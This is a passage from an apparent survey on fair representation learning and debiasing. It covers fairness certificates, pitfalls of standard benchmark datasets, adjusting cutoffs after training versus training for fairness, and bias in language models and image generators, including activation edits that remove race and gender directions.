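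FRG's limits are tighter, but its guarantee is weaker because the proof assumes the best possible adversary, and in practice the adversary is a trained network. Training that network on a frozen encoder avoids the mistake that Elazar and Goldberg exposed, but the guarantee still fails if a stronger model could extract more information. FARE doesn't need this assumption because it counts people in cells. FARE's certificate is therefore safer to rely on for a release to users who may be hostile, provided it is small enough to be useful.

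The risk δ is the chance that a run returns an unfair encoder, and a run that returns "No Solution Found" counts as fair. If 80% of runs returned nothing and 10% returned an unfair encoder, the guarantee would hold at δ = 10% even though half of the returned encoders were unfair. A team also can't rely on the guarantee if it keeps trying until an encoder passes. If an unfair encoder has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of seven independent attempts passes is about 52%.

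### When the population changes

Both guarantees hold only if the encoder is used on people from the same population as those in the audit. In the three-cell example, suppose a lender moves into a region where the shares of group B in the three cells are 20%, 30% and 50% instead of 40%, 30% and 30%, while group A stays the same. If the lender accepts everyone in cell 1, it now accepts 50% of group A and 20% of group B. This gap of 30 percentage points is twice the certified limit.

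Some changes in the data don't affect the guarantees. The parity gap compares rates within groups, so it stays the same if a group grows but is otherwise unchanged. The guarantees also don't use target labels, so, as Luo and colleagues point out, they still hold if the relationship between the label and people's features changes. A certificate for equal opportunity may no longer hold after such a change.

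Jovanović and colleagues tried a mild version of the problem by training FARE on Californian census data from 2015 and testing it on data from 2016. The results got somewhat worse. They also got somewhat worse when the researchers deleted up to 10% of the feature values and filled in typical ones.

A certificate also stops applying if the recipient combines the representation with other data. For example, adding each person's postcode may reveal what the encoder removed. A contract can forbid combining the data, but there is no mathematical way to prevent it.

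Changes in the population are easier to handle. FARE's procedure works for any fixed encoder with a limited number of outputs, so a team can keep the encoder and calculate a new certificate from a fresh sample. The sample must include each person's group, but not their target label if the standard is demographic parity.

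## Comparing methods on the standard datasets

Published results for debiasing methods are often impossible to compare, even when they come from the same dataset. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) found that the accuracies earlier papers reported on the Adult dataset differed by up to 17 percentage points. The methods explain some of this, but the papers also prepared and split the data differently.

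A fair comparison needs the following:

1. Prepare the data once, and give every method the same training, validation and test sets.
2. Put the same effort into tuning each method. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 50 versions of every method on each dataset, all with randomly chosen settings.
3. Run each method at several fairness settings, with several random seeds for each, and report the whole trade-off curve and its spread.
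4. Choose the fairness standard and the lowest acceptable utility before seeing any results. Use the validation set to pick a version of each method, and the test set only to score it.
5. Include ordinary training as a baseline, both as it is and with a separate cutoff for each group.

The third and fourth steps matter because a single result per method can reverse a ranking. Suppose two methods, each run at three fairness settings, have these accuracies:

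| Parity gap | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 84% | 83% |
| 4 points | 83% | 82% |
| 1 point | 79% | 80% |

Even if method 1 is more accurate than method 2 when both have a gap of 4 points, method 2 can look better when the results come from different papers. If one paper reports method 1 at a gap of 10 points and another reports method 2 at a gap of 4, method 2 has a much smaller gap and loses only 2 points of accuracy.

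The choice of minimum accuracy can also determine which method wins. If the minimum is 83%, method 1 reduces the gap to 4 points and method 2 reduces it to 10. If the minimum is 80%, method 2 reduces the gap to 1 point, while method 1 still leaves 4. A researcher who sets the minimum after seeing the results can therefore make either method win. The FairSplit comparison required every method to keep at least 95% of ordinary training's average precision, but a different percentage might have changed the ranking.

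### How much results vary between runs

Han and colleagues trained ordinary models ten times on each dataset, with a new split and seed each time. These are some of the parity gaps, in percentage points.

| Dataset (attribute) | Average gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 16.7 | 0.7 |
| COMPAS (race) | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| German Credit (age) | 12.2 | 6.0 |
| CelebA, smiling (sex) | 14.1 | 1.1 |
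| CelebA, attractive (sex) | 52.4 | 1.3 |

If two equally fair methods each had one independent run on German Credit, the difference between their gaps would have a standard deviation of √2 × 6.0, or about 8.5 points, so one of them could easily appear to have halved the gap. Averaging over ten runs each reduces the standard deviation to 2.7 points. On Adult, it is 1 point even with single runs.

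Other datasets have almost no gap to remove. In a census task that involves predicting whether people have moved house, the parity gap between racial groups was 0.1 points, so no method could show an improvement. The size of the gap depends on the fairness standard, though. When the task was to predict employment, the parity gap between men and women was 0.6 points, but the equalized odds gap was 10.8 points. Han and colleagues advise against using the employment task, but it could still be useful for testing equalized odds.

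### Adult and its replacement

Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are the most common tasks in research on fair classification. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls them a de facto benchmark but acknowledges that they have problems.

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the Adult dataset to the 1994 Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that use it. The dataset's age is a weakness, but its income threshold of $50,000 is a bigger one. The median income at the time was $26,000, and about 24% of people earned more than the threshold, compared with 12% of Black people and 11% of women. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting an income below the threshold. Logistic regression was 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate for women, although models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

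The researchers rebuilt the dataset with everyone's actual income so they could vary the threshold. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. They tuned Zemel's prototypes only at $50,000, so poor settings may explain part of that method's results at other thresholds.

This makes estimates of the accuracy lost to debiasing less reliable. Zhao and Gordon's adversarial network reduced the parity gap on Adult by almost 16 points and lost 0.9 points of accuracy, but a team that predicts a less extreme outcome should expect to lose more. The ranking of methods on Adult may still hold on other datasets, but results on Adult alone can't establish that.

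Ding and colleagues released Folktables, a package that creates prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, to replace the UCI Adult dataset. The survey goes to about 3.5 million US households a year, and answering is mandatory. The five tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time, and each is available for every state from 2014 to 2018. The income task includes 1.66 million people for 2018 alone, about 37% of whom earn more than $50,000.

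Folktables has separate data for each state, and results varied enough between states that a single result proves little. Zemel's method reduced the parity gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Setting separate cutoffs for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by almost 5 in others. A model that satisfied parity in one state often violated it in another, whereas models trained on 2014 data had nearly the same parity gap in 2018. Folktables covers only the United States, so it can't be used to test whether these results hold in other countries.

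### COMPAS

The COMPAS data describe defendants in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The labels come from public criminal records, so they show whether the authorities recorded a new offense, not whether the defendant committed one. Uneven policing therefore biases the labels.

*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarizes Bao and colleagues' objections to using COMPAS as a benchmark. They argue that the errors in its labels can't be measured, because there is no reliable record to compare them with, and that the data on race and the other features are biased too. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) repeats the advice not to demonstrate new methods on COMPAS, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate about criminal justice.

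The COMPAS data also contain a processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of data if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. Suppose 600 defendants have two years of records and 240 of them reoffended, a rate of 40%. Another 400 have shorter records, and 100 of them have already reoffended. Adding only those 100 raises the rate to 340 out of 700, or 49%.

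A smaller parity gap on COMPAS is still a real change in a model's decisions. But accuracy and equalized odds depend on the labels, so we can't tell from COMPAS whether a method is fairer to people who did not reoffend, or how much it reduces the number of correct predictions.

### German Credit

The 1,000 German Credit records date from 1973 to 1975. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version, released because the original has "severe errors in the coding information". According to the same source, bad credits are heavily oversampled. They make up 30% of the data, so accuracy on this dataset doesn't indicate how well a model would do on a bank's real applicants.

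According to Cruz and Hardt, the coding errors make it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. All results on debiasing German Credit by sex are therefore unreliable, including those in Han and colleagues' benchmark.

Age is a better attribute, but even a test set of 300 people contains only about 33 young customers with a good-risk label. If a model's true-positive rate for them is 80%, the margin of error is about 14 points. German Credit is adequate for checking that code runs, but not for ranking methods.

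### CelebA

CelebA's 40 labels include both facts and opinions. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) classifies smiling as objective and attractiveness, which depends entirely on the observer, as subjective. When FairSplit loses average precision on "attractive", its predictions agree less with the annotators' opinions, but we can't tell whether they are worse in any other sense.

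Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label the same faces independently. The two labelers agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. On high cheekbones, pointed nose and oval face, they agreed essentially at random. CelebA also contains 5,068 repeated appearances of a face, and depending on the attribute, between 10 and 860 of them have contradictory labels.

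These errors affect an earlier estimate by Dehdashtian and colleagues that no model could predict high cheekbones from CelebA photographs with much more than 80% accuracy. If people can't agree on who has high cheekbones, much of the shortfall may come from the labels, and better photographs wouldn't help. Wu and colleagues estimated that 20% of the positive labels for "mouth slightly open" were wrong, and correcting the labels produced a more accurate model than any reported before.

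### Two large comparisons of training methods

Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on tabular data, images and text, all with two groups and a yes-or-no label. They compared ordinary training with methods that change how a model learns. Penalizing the HSIC between predictions and group gave the best overall trade-off between utility and fairness, although it did less well on images than on tabular data. For most methods, a larger fairness weight gave a smaller gap between the groups, but the results for AdvDebias were scattered and showed no consistent relationship with the weight. AdvDebias also performed unevenly in the FairSplit experiments.

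Of the fairness methods compared, the adversarial method LAFTR had the most stable fairness during training. It was also the only one designed to produce a fair representation, since the others act on predictions. The benchmark therefore supports HSIC as a penalty on predictions but doesn't test it on an embedding.

*MEDFAIR* (2022) compares 11 algorithms on 10 medical imaging datasets, using more than 7,000 trained models. No algorithm did significantly better than ordinary training. Jones and colleagues add that the benchmark found no statistically meaningful differences among the fair-representation methods either.

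The rule for choosing which trained version to keep affected the results for the worst-served group. Suppose one version has an average AUC of 0.85 across groups and 0.78 for its worst group, while another has 0.84 and 0.81. Choosing by average AUC keeps the first, while choosing by worst-group AUC keeps the second. If a paper uses one rule for its own method and another for ordinary training, the improvement may come entirely from the difference in rules.

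In 660 runs, Jones and colleagues got results consistent with those in *MEDFAIR* when the training and test data came from the same source. They point out that models trained on biased data are hard to test on unbiased data, because a team with unbiased data could simply train on it. They also suggest that the field may need standard research protocols and reporting guidelines like those for clinical trials.

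### How adjustment after training works

The simplest alternative leaves the model alone and changes its cutoffs. For demographic parity, the most accurate rule has a simple form if the model's predicted probabilities are correct. With groups a and b making up shares p_a and p_b of the population, accept a person if their predicted probability of a positive label is above

½ + t / (2p_a) in group a

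½ − t / (2p_b) in group b

At t = 0 both cutoffs are 0.5, which is the most accurate rule without a fairness requirement. If group a has the higher acceptance rate, raising t narrows the gap, and a computer can quickly find the smallest t that meets the chosen limit. If group a makes up 70% of people and the other group 30%, t = 0.12 gives cutoffs of 0.586 and 0.30, respectively. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because changing its acceptance rate by one point affects fewer people. At these cutoffs, narrowing the gap by another point would reduce accuracy by the same amount whichever group's cutoff moved.

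Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two rates have to match across groups. Among the 200 applicants in the example, the true-positive and false-positive rates are 80% and 10% in group A, and 60% and 6.25% in group B. Suppose a lower cutoff for group B raises its rates to 75% and 15%. Each rate then differs by 5 points between the groups. To close the gap, the organization could apply the cutoff to a random six-sevenths of group A's applicants and accept 45% of the remaining seventh by lottery. Group A's rates would then also be 75% and 15%, but its accuracy would fall from 86% to 81%.

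The lottery is unnecessary when the limit is 5 points instead of zero. Earlier studies usually adjusted predictions to exact equality and compared the results with methods that were allowed some inequality, which made adjustment look worse than it was. Cruz and Hardt wrote the problem as a linear program, a type of optimization that standard software solves efficiently, so that they could adjust predictions to any limit.

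### Does training for fairness beat adjustment?

Ding and colleagues compared adjustment with Zemel's prototypes on the national income task. They used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and measured the gap between white and Black people.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 17.7 |
| Zemel's prototypes | 78.7% | 16.6 |
| Separate cutoffs | 79.2% | 0.3 |

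Separate cutoffs were better on both measures. The table has only one result per method, so another setting of the prototypes might have done better. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat adjustment on any of their datasets.

Cruz and Hardt tested this idea for equalized odds with 11,000 models. They paired four ordinary types of model with five fairness methods, for 20 combinations including the ordinary models on their own. Two of the methods, Zemel's prototypes and a filter that removes correlation with the group, change the input data. They trained 1,000 models on each of the five Folktables tasks with four racial groups, and ran further experiments with two groups and on a medical survey.

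Cruz and Hardt also had to separate the quality of a fairness method from that of the underlying model. Suppose an ordinary model is 85% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a fairness-trained model is 82% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt reset the second model's cutoffs to maximize its accuracy, a step they call unprocessing. If it then reaches only 84%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and adjusting it to a gap of 5 points should work at least as well as the fairness-trained model.

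On every task, they took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its cutoffs to meet a range of fairness limits. At every level of fairness, it was at least as accurate as every other model, within the margin of error. Zemel's prototypes could reach small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

On three of the five tasks, however, the best underlying model came from a fairness method. Two of these models used the correlation filter, and the third used a method that changes the training procedure. So training for fairness can improve the scores themselves. But one of the methods took about ten times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, which may have given it an advantage even with equal numbers of tuning attempts.

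The result has a theoretical explanation. Hardt and colleagues had proved that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting them is close to the best way of satisfying equalized odds. Gradient boosting probably produces such scores on census data with a dozen or so columns. Other researchers have constructed examples in which adjustment does badly. Cruz and Hardt also did not test images or text, where an ordinary model's scores may be further from the best possible.

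### When adjustment is not an option

Separate cutoffs require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, which rules them out for US employment tests and for organizations that don't have that information. Shkabrii and colleagues cite this requirement as a drawback of adjustment, and Han and colleagues cite it as a reason to study training methods. A party that releases embeddings also can't adjust the decisions its recipients make.

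Cutoffs chosen for one population may also be unsuitable for another, as the results from different states show. This problem is easier to fix than a biased encoder, because choosing new cutoffs requires only a new labeled sample, not retraining.

### A representation designed for later adjustment

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, June 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), trains a representation so that adjusting the cutoffs later reduces accuracy less.

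For example, if the cutoffs of 0.586 and 0.30 give full parity, the rule turns away people in group a whose probability is between 0.5 and 0.586. Turning away someone with a probability of 0.58 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 2 × 0.58 − 1 = 0.16. If the organization relaxes the limit slightly and the cutoff falls to 0.57, it regains that 0.16. For someone at 0.51 it regains only 0.02, and only when the limit has almost disappeared. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest if the people between 0.5 and the parity cutoff have scores close to the parity cutoff.

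GFB trains two parts together. The classifier learns to predict the label as well as possible from the current representation. The encoder minimizes

(1 − λ) × distance to the fairest cutoff + λ × prediction loss

where the distance counts only people whose scores lie between the ordinary cutoff and the fairest one. The fairest cutoff changes as the encoder changes, so the method recalculates it at each step. After training, the organization can choose any parity limit without retraining.

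Sakata and Fukuchi compared trade-off curves by hypervolume, the area of the accuracy-fairness chart made up of points that the curve matches or beats on both measures. Higher values are better. The figures are averages over five runs, and the last column shows the better of two methods that need a new model for every fairness setting.

| Dataset | Adjustment alone | GFB | Best method that needs retraining |
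|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace (face photographs) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

The improvement over adjustment alone is clear on CelebA, at several times the standard deviation. On Adult it is smaller than the variation between runs, and on COMPAS the scores for adjustment alone had a standard deviation of 0.084. This fits the theory behind Cruz and Hardt's result, because adjustment should be hard to improve on for a small table of census data and easier for photographs. However, two image datasets and one adjustment method are not enough to confirm this.

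GFB works only for demographic parity and similar standards, not equalized odds, and only with two groups and two labels. It has a separate encoder for each group and uses group membership in its decisions, so it doesn't help where the law forbids separate cutoffs. It also isn't designed to hide group membership.

### The case for representation methods after these comparisons

An organization that makes its own decisions from tabular data, and is allowed to use group membership, has little reason to debias a representation. It should train the most accurate model it can and adjust the cutoffs for each group. A representation method proposed for this use should have to beat that baseline, but many papers don't include it.

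The comparisons provide much less evidence about images and text. Of the methods that learn a fair representation, Cruz and Hardt tested only one, from 2013, and Han and colleagues tested only LAFTR. Neither study included FairSplit or any method that erases an attribute from finished embeddings. *MEDFAIR* and Jones and colleagues tested newer methods on images, but they mainly examined whether these make diagnosis more accurate for each group, not whether they equalize acceptance rates without losing too much accuracy.

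These benchmarks also score decisions, where representation methods have the least to offer. Only a changed representation, not adjusted cutoffs, can limit what a recipient learns about people's groups. Cerrato and colleagues tested this directly in AutoML experiments and found that half of the eight methods failed. A team that needs a representation to hide an attribute should therefore test each method for leakage first, then use the trade-off curve to choose among those that pass.

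## Reusing a debiased representation in new tasks and large models

The benchmarks mostly tested each method on the same task and population used to train it, but a debiased representation is meant to be useful beyond them. Zemel and colleagues hoped it would make any later classifier fair without further work. Whether the debiasing lasts depends on what changes afterwards, whether the task, the population or the model itself.

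### Limits on any reusable repair

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, proved that no useful representation can guarantee fairness in every later use.

No representation that distinguishes between people can guarantee demographic parity in every population. Any such representation allows a decision rule that accepts some people and rejects others, and that rule must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. If the population changed so that everyone in the first group had the features of the accepted person and everyone in the second had those of the rejected person, the parity gap would be 100 points.

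The paper illustrates this with a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, while the training data contained 10,000 and 20,000. By the paper's definition, the change in group sizes alone does no harm, because they don't affect the parity gap. The harm comes from changes in who applies within each group, as when the lender in the earlier example moved to a new region.

A new task can cause trouble even if the population stays the same. Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan and which will stay customers for five years. The outcomes for 200 applicants are as follows.

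| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repay and stay | 20 | 10 |
| Repay and leave | 20 | 10 |
| Default and stay | 15 | 20 |
| Default and leave | 45 | 60 |

In both groups, half of the people who repay and a quarter of those who default will stay. A rule that accepts exactly the people who will stay therefore satisfies equalized odds when the task is to predict repayment. But a rule that accepts exactly the people who will repay violates equalized odds when the task is to predict who stays, because 57% of the people who stay in group A repay, compared with 33% in group B.

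Lechner and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If a representation allows perfect predictions for two tasks, every rule built on it can satisfy equalized odds for both tasks only if each task has the same base rate in both groups. The exceptions are trivial, such as two tasks whose labels are exact opposites. When base rates differ, no representation can guarantee sufficiency even for one task, because every representation allows a rule that accepts everyone, and that rule violates sufficiency.

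These results make strong demands. They require every possible rule to be fair, including one that someone designed to discriminate, and they let the population change without limit. The theorem about two tasks also assumes perfect accuracy, which real data seldom allow. A designer who knows the future population can still guarantee demographic parity, and a small change in the population weakens the guarantee only a little:

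new parity gap ≤ old limit on the gap + TV_a + TV_b

TV_a and TV_b are the total variation distances between each group's old and new distributions of representations. If the old limit on the gap is 5 points and each group's distribution shifts by 3, no rule can have a gap above 11 points.

*Fair Representation* (2021) reaches a more positive result for unknown tasks. It proves that one representation can exactly satisfy seven group-fairness standards when base rates are equal, and gives approximate guarantees when they differ.

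Lechner and colleagues also show that two sets of features can each allow only fair rules but allow a completely unfair one when combined. An organization that has released one debiased representation of some people should therefore audit a second release together with the first.

### New tasks in the same population

Madras and colleagues used the medical and insurance records of more than 60,000 patients to test how well LAFTR transfers to new tasks. The sensitive attribute was whether a patient was over 70. They trained the encoder to reconstruct the records while also training it against an equalized-odds adversary for one label, an index of the risk of death. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary networks on its output to predict insurance claims for ten medical conditions.

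The equalized odds gap (the sum of the two error-rate gaps) averaged 26.1 points over the ten tasks for networks trained on the raw data and 15.8 points for LAFTR, which was only slightly less accurate. The paper reports an average reduction of about 20%, but its figures for the individual tasks work out to about 40%. LAFTR was the fairest of five methods on seven tasks. An encoder trained to predict the original label fairly did little to reduce the gap on the new labels. Its gap averaged 23.2 points, compared with 24.4 for an encoder trained without a fairness term. This is good evidence for applying the fairness loss to the representation itself when it will be reused.

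The improvement was uneven, however. For claims about metabolic conditions, LAFTR's gap was still 43.9 points.

Shkabrii and colleagues ran a similar test with FairSplit on three large image encoders: DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, and two versions of CLIP. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to predict high cheekbones in CelebA photographs while hiding sex. They then kept the fair part fixed and, without using any sex labels, trained a new linear classifier on it to predict whether the person is young.

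| Encoder | Parity gap, ordinary training | Parity gap, FairSplit | Average precision, ordinary training | Average precision, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 96.5 | 93.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 96.6 | 93.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 95.2 | 90.9 |

The repair cut the parity gap on the new task by 48% to 61% and lowered average precision by 3 to 4 points. The equalized odds gap fell even further, for example from 35.3 to 7.1 points on DINOv2.

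Neither experiment contradicts the impossibility results, because both measured ordinary classifiers, whereas the theorems cover every possible rule. A hostile recipient could exploit FairSplit's representation, since neural-network probes can still recover sex from the fair part of CLIP embeddings. Both experiments also drew the new task's data from the same dataset as the old one, so they provide evidence about new tasks but not new populations.

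### When fine-tuning overrides the repair

Early studies of language models suggested that debiasing a representation did little to reduce bias in the applications built on it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of bias measurement across hundreds of models. One was WEAT, which tests word embeddings for associations such as male words being closer to words about careers and female words closer to words about family. The other was the difference between groups in precision or true-positive rate in a finished application.

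The researchers debiased some embeddings and made others more biased, then used both kinds to detect hate speech in English and Spanish and to work out whom English pronouns refer to. In a few conditions the two measurements had a moderately high correlation, but in most they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

Katô and Miyao (2024) objected in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the two measurements often covered different biases. When they chose words to match the application, they found moderate to high correlations for some applications and almost none for others. A lower bias score for an embedding is therefore weak evidence that an application using it will be fairer.

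In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) debiased the embeddings inside the language model RoBERTa and then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to predict occupations in Bias in Bios. However strongly they debiased it, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". A model trained from random weights had nearly the same disparities.

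The fine-tuning data explained most of the bias. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the model's original bias changed the ratio by only 0.5%. But balancing the number of men and women in each occupation also didn't help the pretrained model. Steed and colleagues point out that this resampling leaves the sentences unchanged, so differences in how people write about men and women remain.

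In their second task, detecting toxic comments, the original model played a somewhat larger role. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also found some promise in debiasing a model before others fine-tune it. The safest conclusion from this period is that fine-tuning can undo debiasing, so the fine-tuned model needs to be tested.

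### Prompting leaves the bias in place

Many organizations now adapt a language model by writing instructions for it instead of fine-tuning it. Its weights stay the same, so no new data can override its biases. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), researchers at Apple found that a model's own bias strongly predicted its bias after prompting. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender in pronoun resolution, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering. None of the debiasing prompts they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

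Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same weakness in hiring. They gave language models real résumés for IT jobs and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé appeared with different names and pronouns, so a difference in interview rates could come only from the race or gender they suggested. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the results are averaged over all four.

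These instructions worked in a simple prompt. The four open models the researchers tested, whose internals anyone can edit, had racial gaps of about 2 points or less. When the researchers added details that a real employer would include, such as the job's location, the company's name and text from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points.

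Every gap favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Gaps of similar size remained after the language about diversity, an obvious possible cause, was deleted from Meta's text. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet gave different answers to candidates who differed only in those respects.

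### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal states of the four open models, which are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every word it reads. They did this separately at each layer:

1. Average the internal states over a set of artificial decision prompts about Black people, and again over matching prompts about white people. Do the same for men and women.
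2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives one direction u for race and another for gender.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups' average components along u.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move the component of every internal state v along u to the midpoint:

   v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

   The full edit subtracts one such term for race and one for gender.

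For example, if the two groups average 3 and 1 along the race direction, b is 2. Every internal state's component along that direction is then set to 2, so a component of 2.6 becomes 2.

The gaps in interview rates fell to less than 1 point in most cases and stayed below 2.5 points in all cases. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The researchers had found the directions with short artificial prompts about many kinds of decision, so the edit transferred to a new task. Such edits don't always transfer well. Karvonen and Marks cite a similar study on two smaller models, in which erasing race removed about half of the bias and generalized poorly to new prompts.

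The table shows what else changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the acceptance rates are for the realistic prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
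| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

General ability fell by half a point or less in two models and by 3.7 points in the worst case. Setting the components to zero instead of the midpoint made the Gemma-3 models stop giving valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias, but that is hard to believe for Gemma-3 12B, whose average rate rose by 13.5 points. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups by raising the lower rate would increase the average by only 6 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient, which an employer would have to check for separately.

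The experiment has no record of which candidates would have done well in the job, so it can't show whether the edited models make better or worse choices. It also covers only Black and white men and women in one field of work, and its prompts didn't include detailed job descriptions.

### How the edit relates to linear erasure

The edit removes one direction from the internal states, much as LEACE does from embeddings. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing the component along the difference between the group means is the same as LEACE if the internal states have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction.

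Real internal states don't meet these conditions, and Karvonen and Marks correct for this only partly. They use the standard deviations to choose the direction but then apply it to the unscaled values, and they ignore correlations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the group means differ by 1.6 in both coordinates and the variances are 4 and 1. LEACE makes the means coincide, but Karvonen and Marks's edit would leave them 0.64 apart on the first coordinate and 0.32 apart on the second, so a linear probe could still tell the groups apart.

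An employer who uses only the model's decisions may care about gaps in interview rates but not about traces of race and gender left in the model's internal states. Karvonen and Marks did not set out to erase every such trace. But a team that wants to release those internal states with race hidden should use LEACE or a nonlinear eraser, fitted to the kind of text the model will process, and then run probes to check whether race can still be recovered.

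### CLIP-type models and image generators

FairSplit's results on CLIP features depend heavily on the task. When Shkabrii and colleagues trained it to predict smiling, the parity gap fell from 15.2 to 8.5 points, while average precision fell only from 97.9 to 97.0. For wavy hair, where the base-rate gap is 31 points, the parity gap fell from 35.4 points but was still 26.6, and average precision fell from 85.6 to 83.3. These tests used classifiers built on CLIP's image embeddings and left CLIP's matching of images with text unchanged, so they don't show whether FairSplit would make image search fairer.

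Settings that suit one encoder can also leave too much of the gap, or reduce precision too much, with another. The researchers used the same FairSplit settings with five pretrained encoders to predict "attractive". With EfficientNetV2-S, the gap fell from 50.6 to 31.2 points and average precision dropped by 2.3 points. With MobileNetV4-S, the gap fell from 51.6 to 19.3 points, but average precision dropped by 9.3 points.

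In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) treat several biases at once because repairing one can make another worse. Their method first trains an encoder for each known source of bias, such as lipstick or heavy makeup in a classifier that predicts sex. It then fine-tunes the main encoder, penalizing it for relying on the features those encoders learned. They report that this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by up to 8% and halved bias amplification.

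In image generators, the setting for how strictly an image follows the prompt also affects bias. Roos and colleagues explain how this setting, the guidance scale w, works. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combines them:

prediction = with prompt + w × (with prompt − without prompt)

A larger w exaggerates whatever difference the prompt makes, so if the word "lawyer" shifts the picture toward men, it exaggerates that shift too. A larger w also usually gives better-looking images that follow the prompt more closely but vary less, so lowering it to reduce bias can reduce quality. Changing w doesn't require retraining the model, which makes it an easy thing to try first.

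Linear edits also work inside image generators. Gaintseva and colleagues extend LEACE from erasing a concept to switching it for another, by reversing the covariance between the internal states and the concept instead of setting it to zero. They report more reliable switching and fewer side effects than with standard edits, in both language models and image generators. In principle, switching could balance a generator's output. If 95% of its pictures of lawyers show men, perfectly switching the sex in a random half of the pictures would produce equal numbers of men and women.

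### Checks to repeat after a change

- **A new task.** Calculate the base rates for the new label in each group, since they determine how many errors demographic parity will force. Train a linear classifier and a neural network on both the original and the repaired representation, and compare accuracy and error rates for each group.
- **A new population.** Collect a fresh sample that records people's groups. Within each group, train a probe to distinguish the old sample from the new one. Twice its balanced accuracy minus 1 estimates how far the group has shifted, though a better probe might find a larger shift. If the shift is more than a few points, recalculate any certificate and choose new cutoffs.
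- **A new or updated model.** Fit the edit again, because a direction that represents gender in one model has no particular meaning in another. Measure general ability and the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups. Fine-tuning counts as an update.
- **A new prompt or new generation settings.** Test the exact prompt and settings that will be in use. For a language model, submit each document twice with only the name changed. If 5% of 1,000 such pairs get different decisions, the margin of error on the gap is about 1.4 points, compared with more than 4 points for two separate samples of 1,000 people when about half are accepted.
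- **Any new repair.** Measure the gaps for attributes that the repair did not target, including combinations such as race and sex together.
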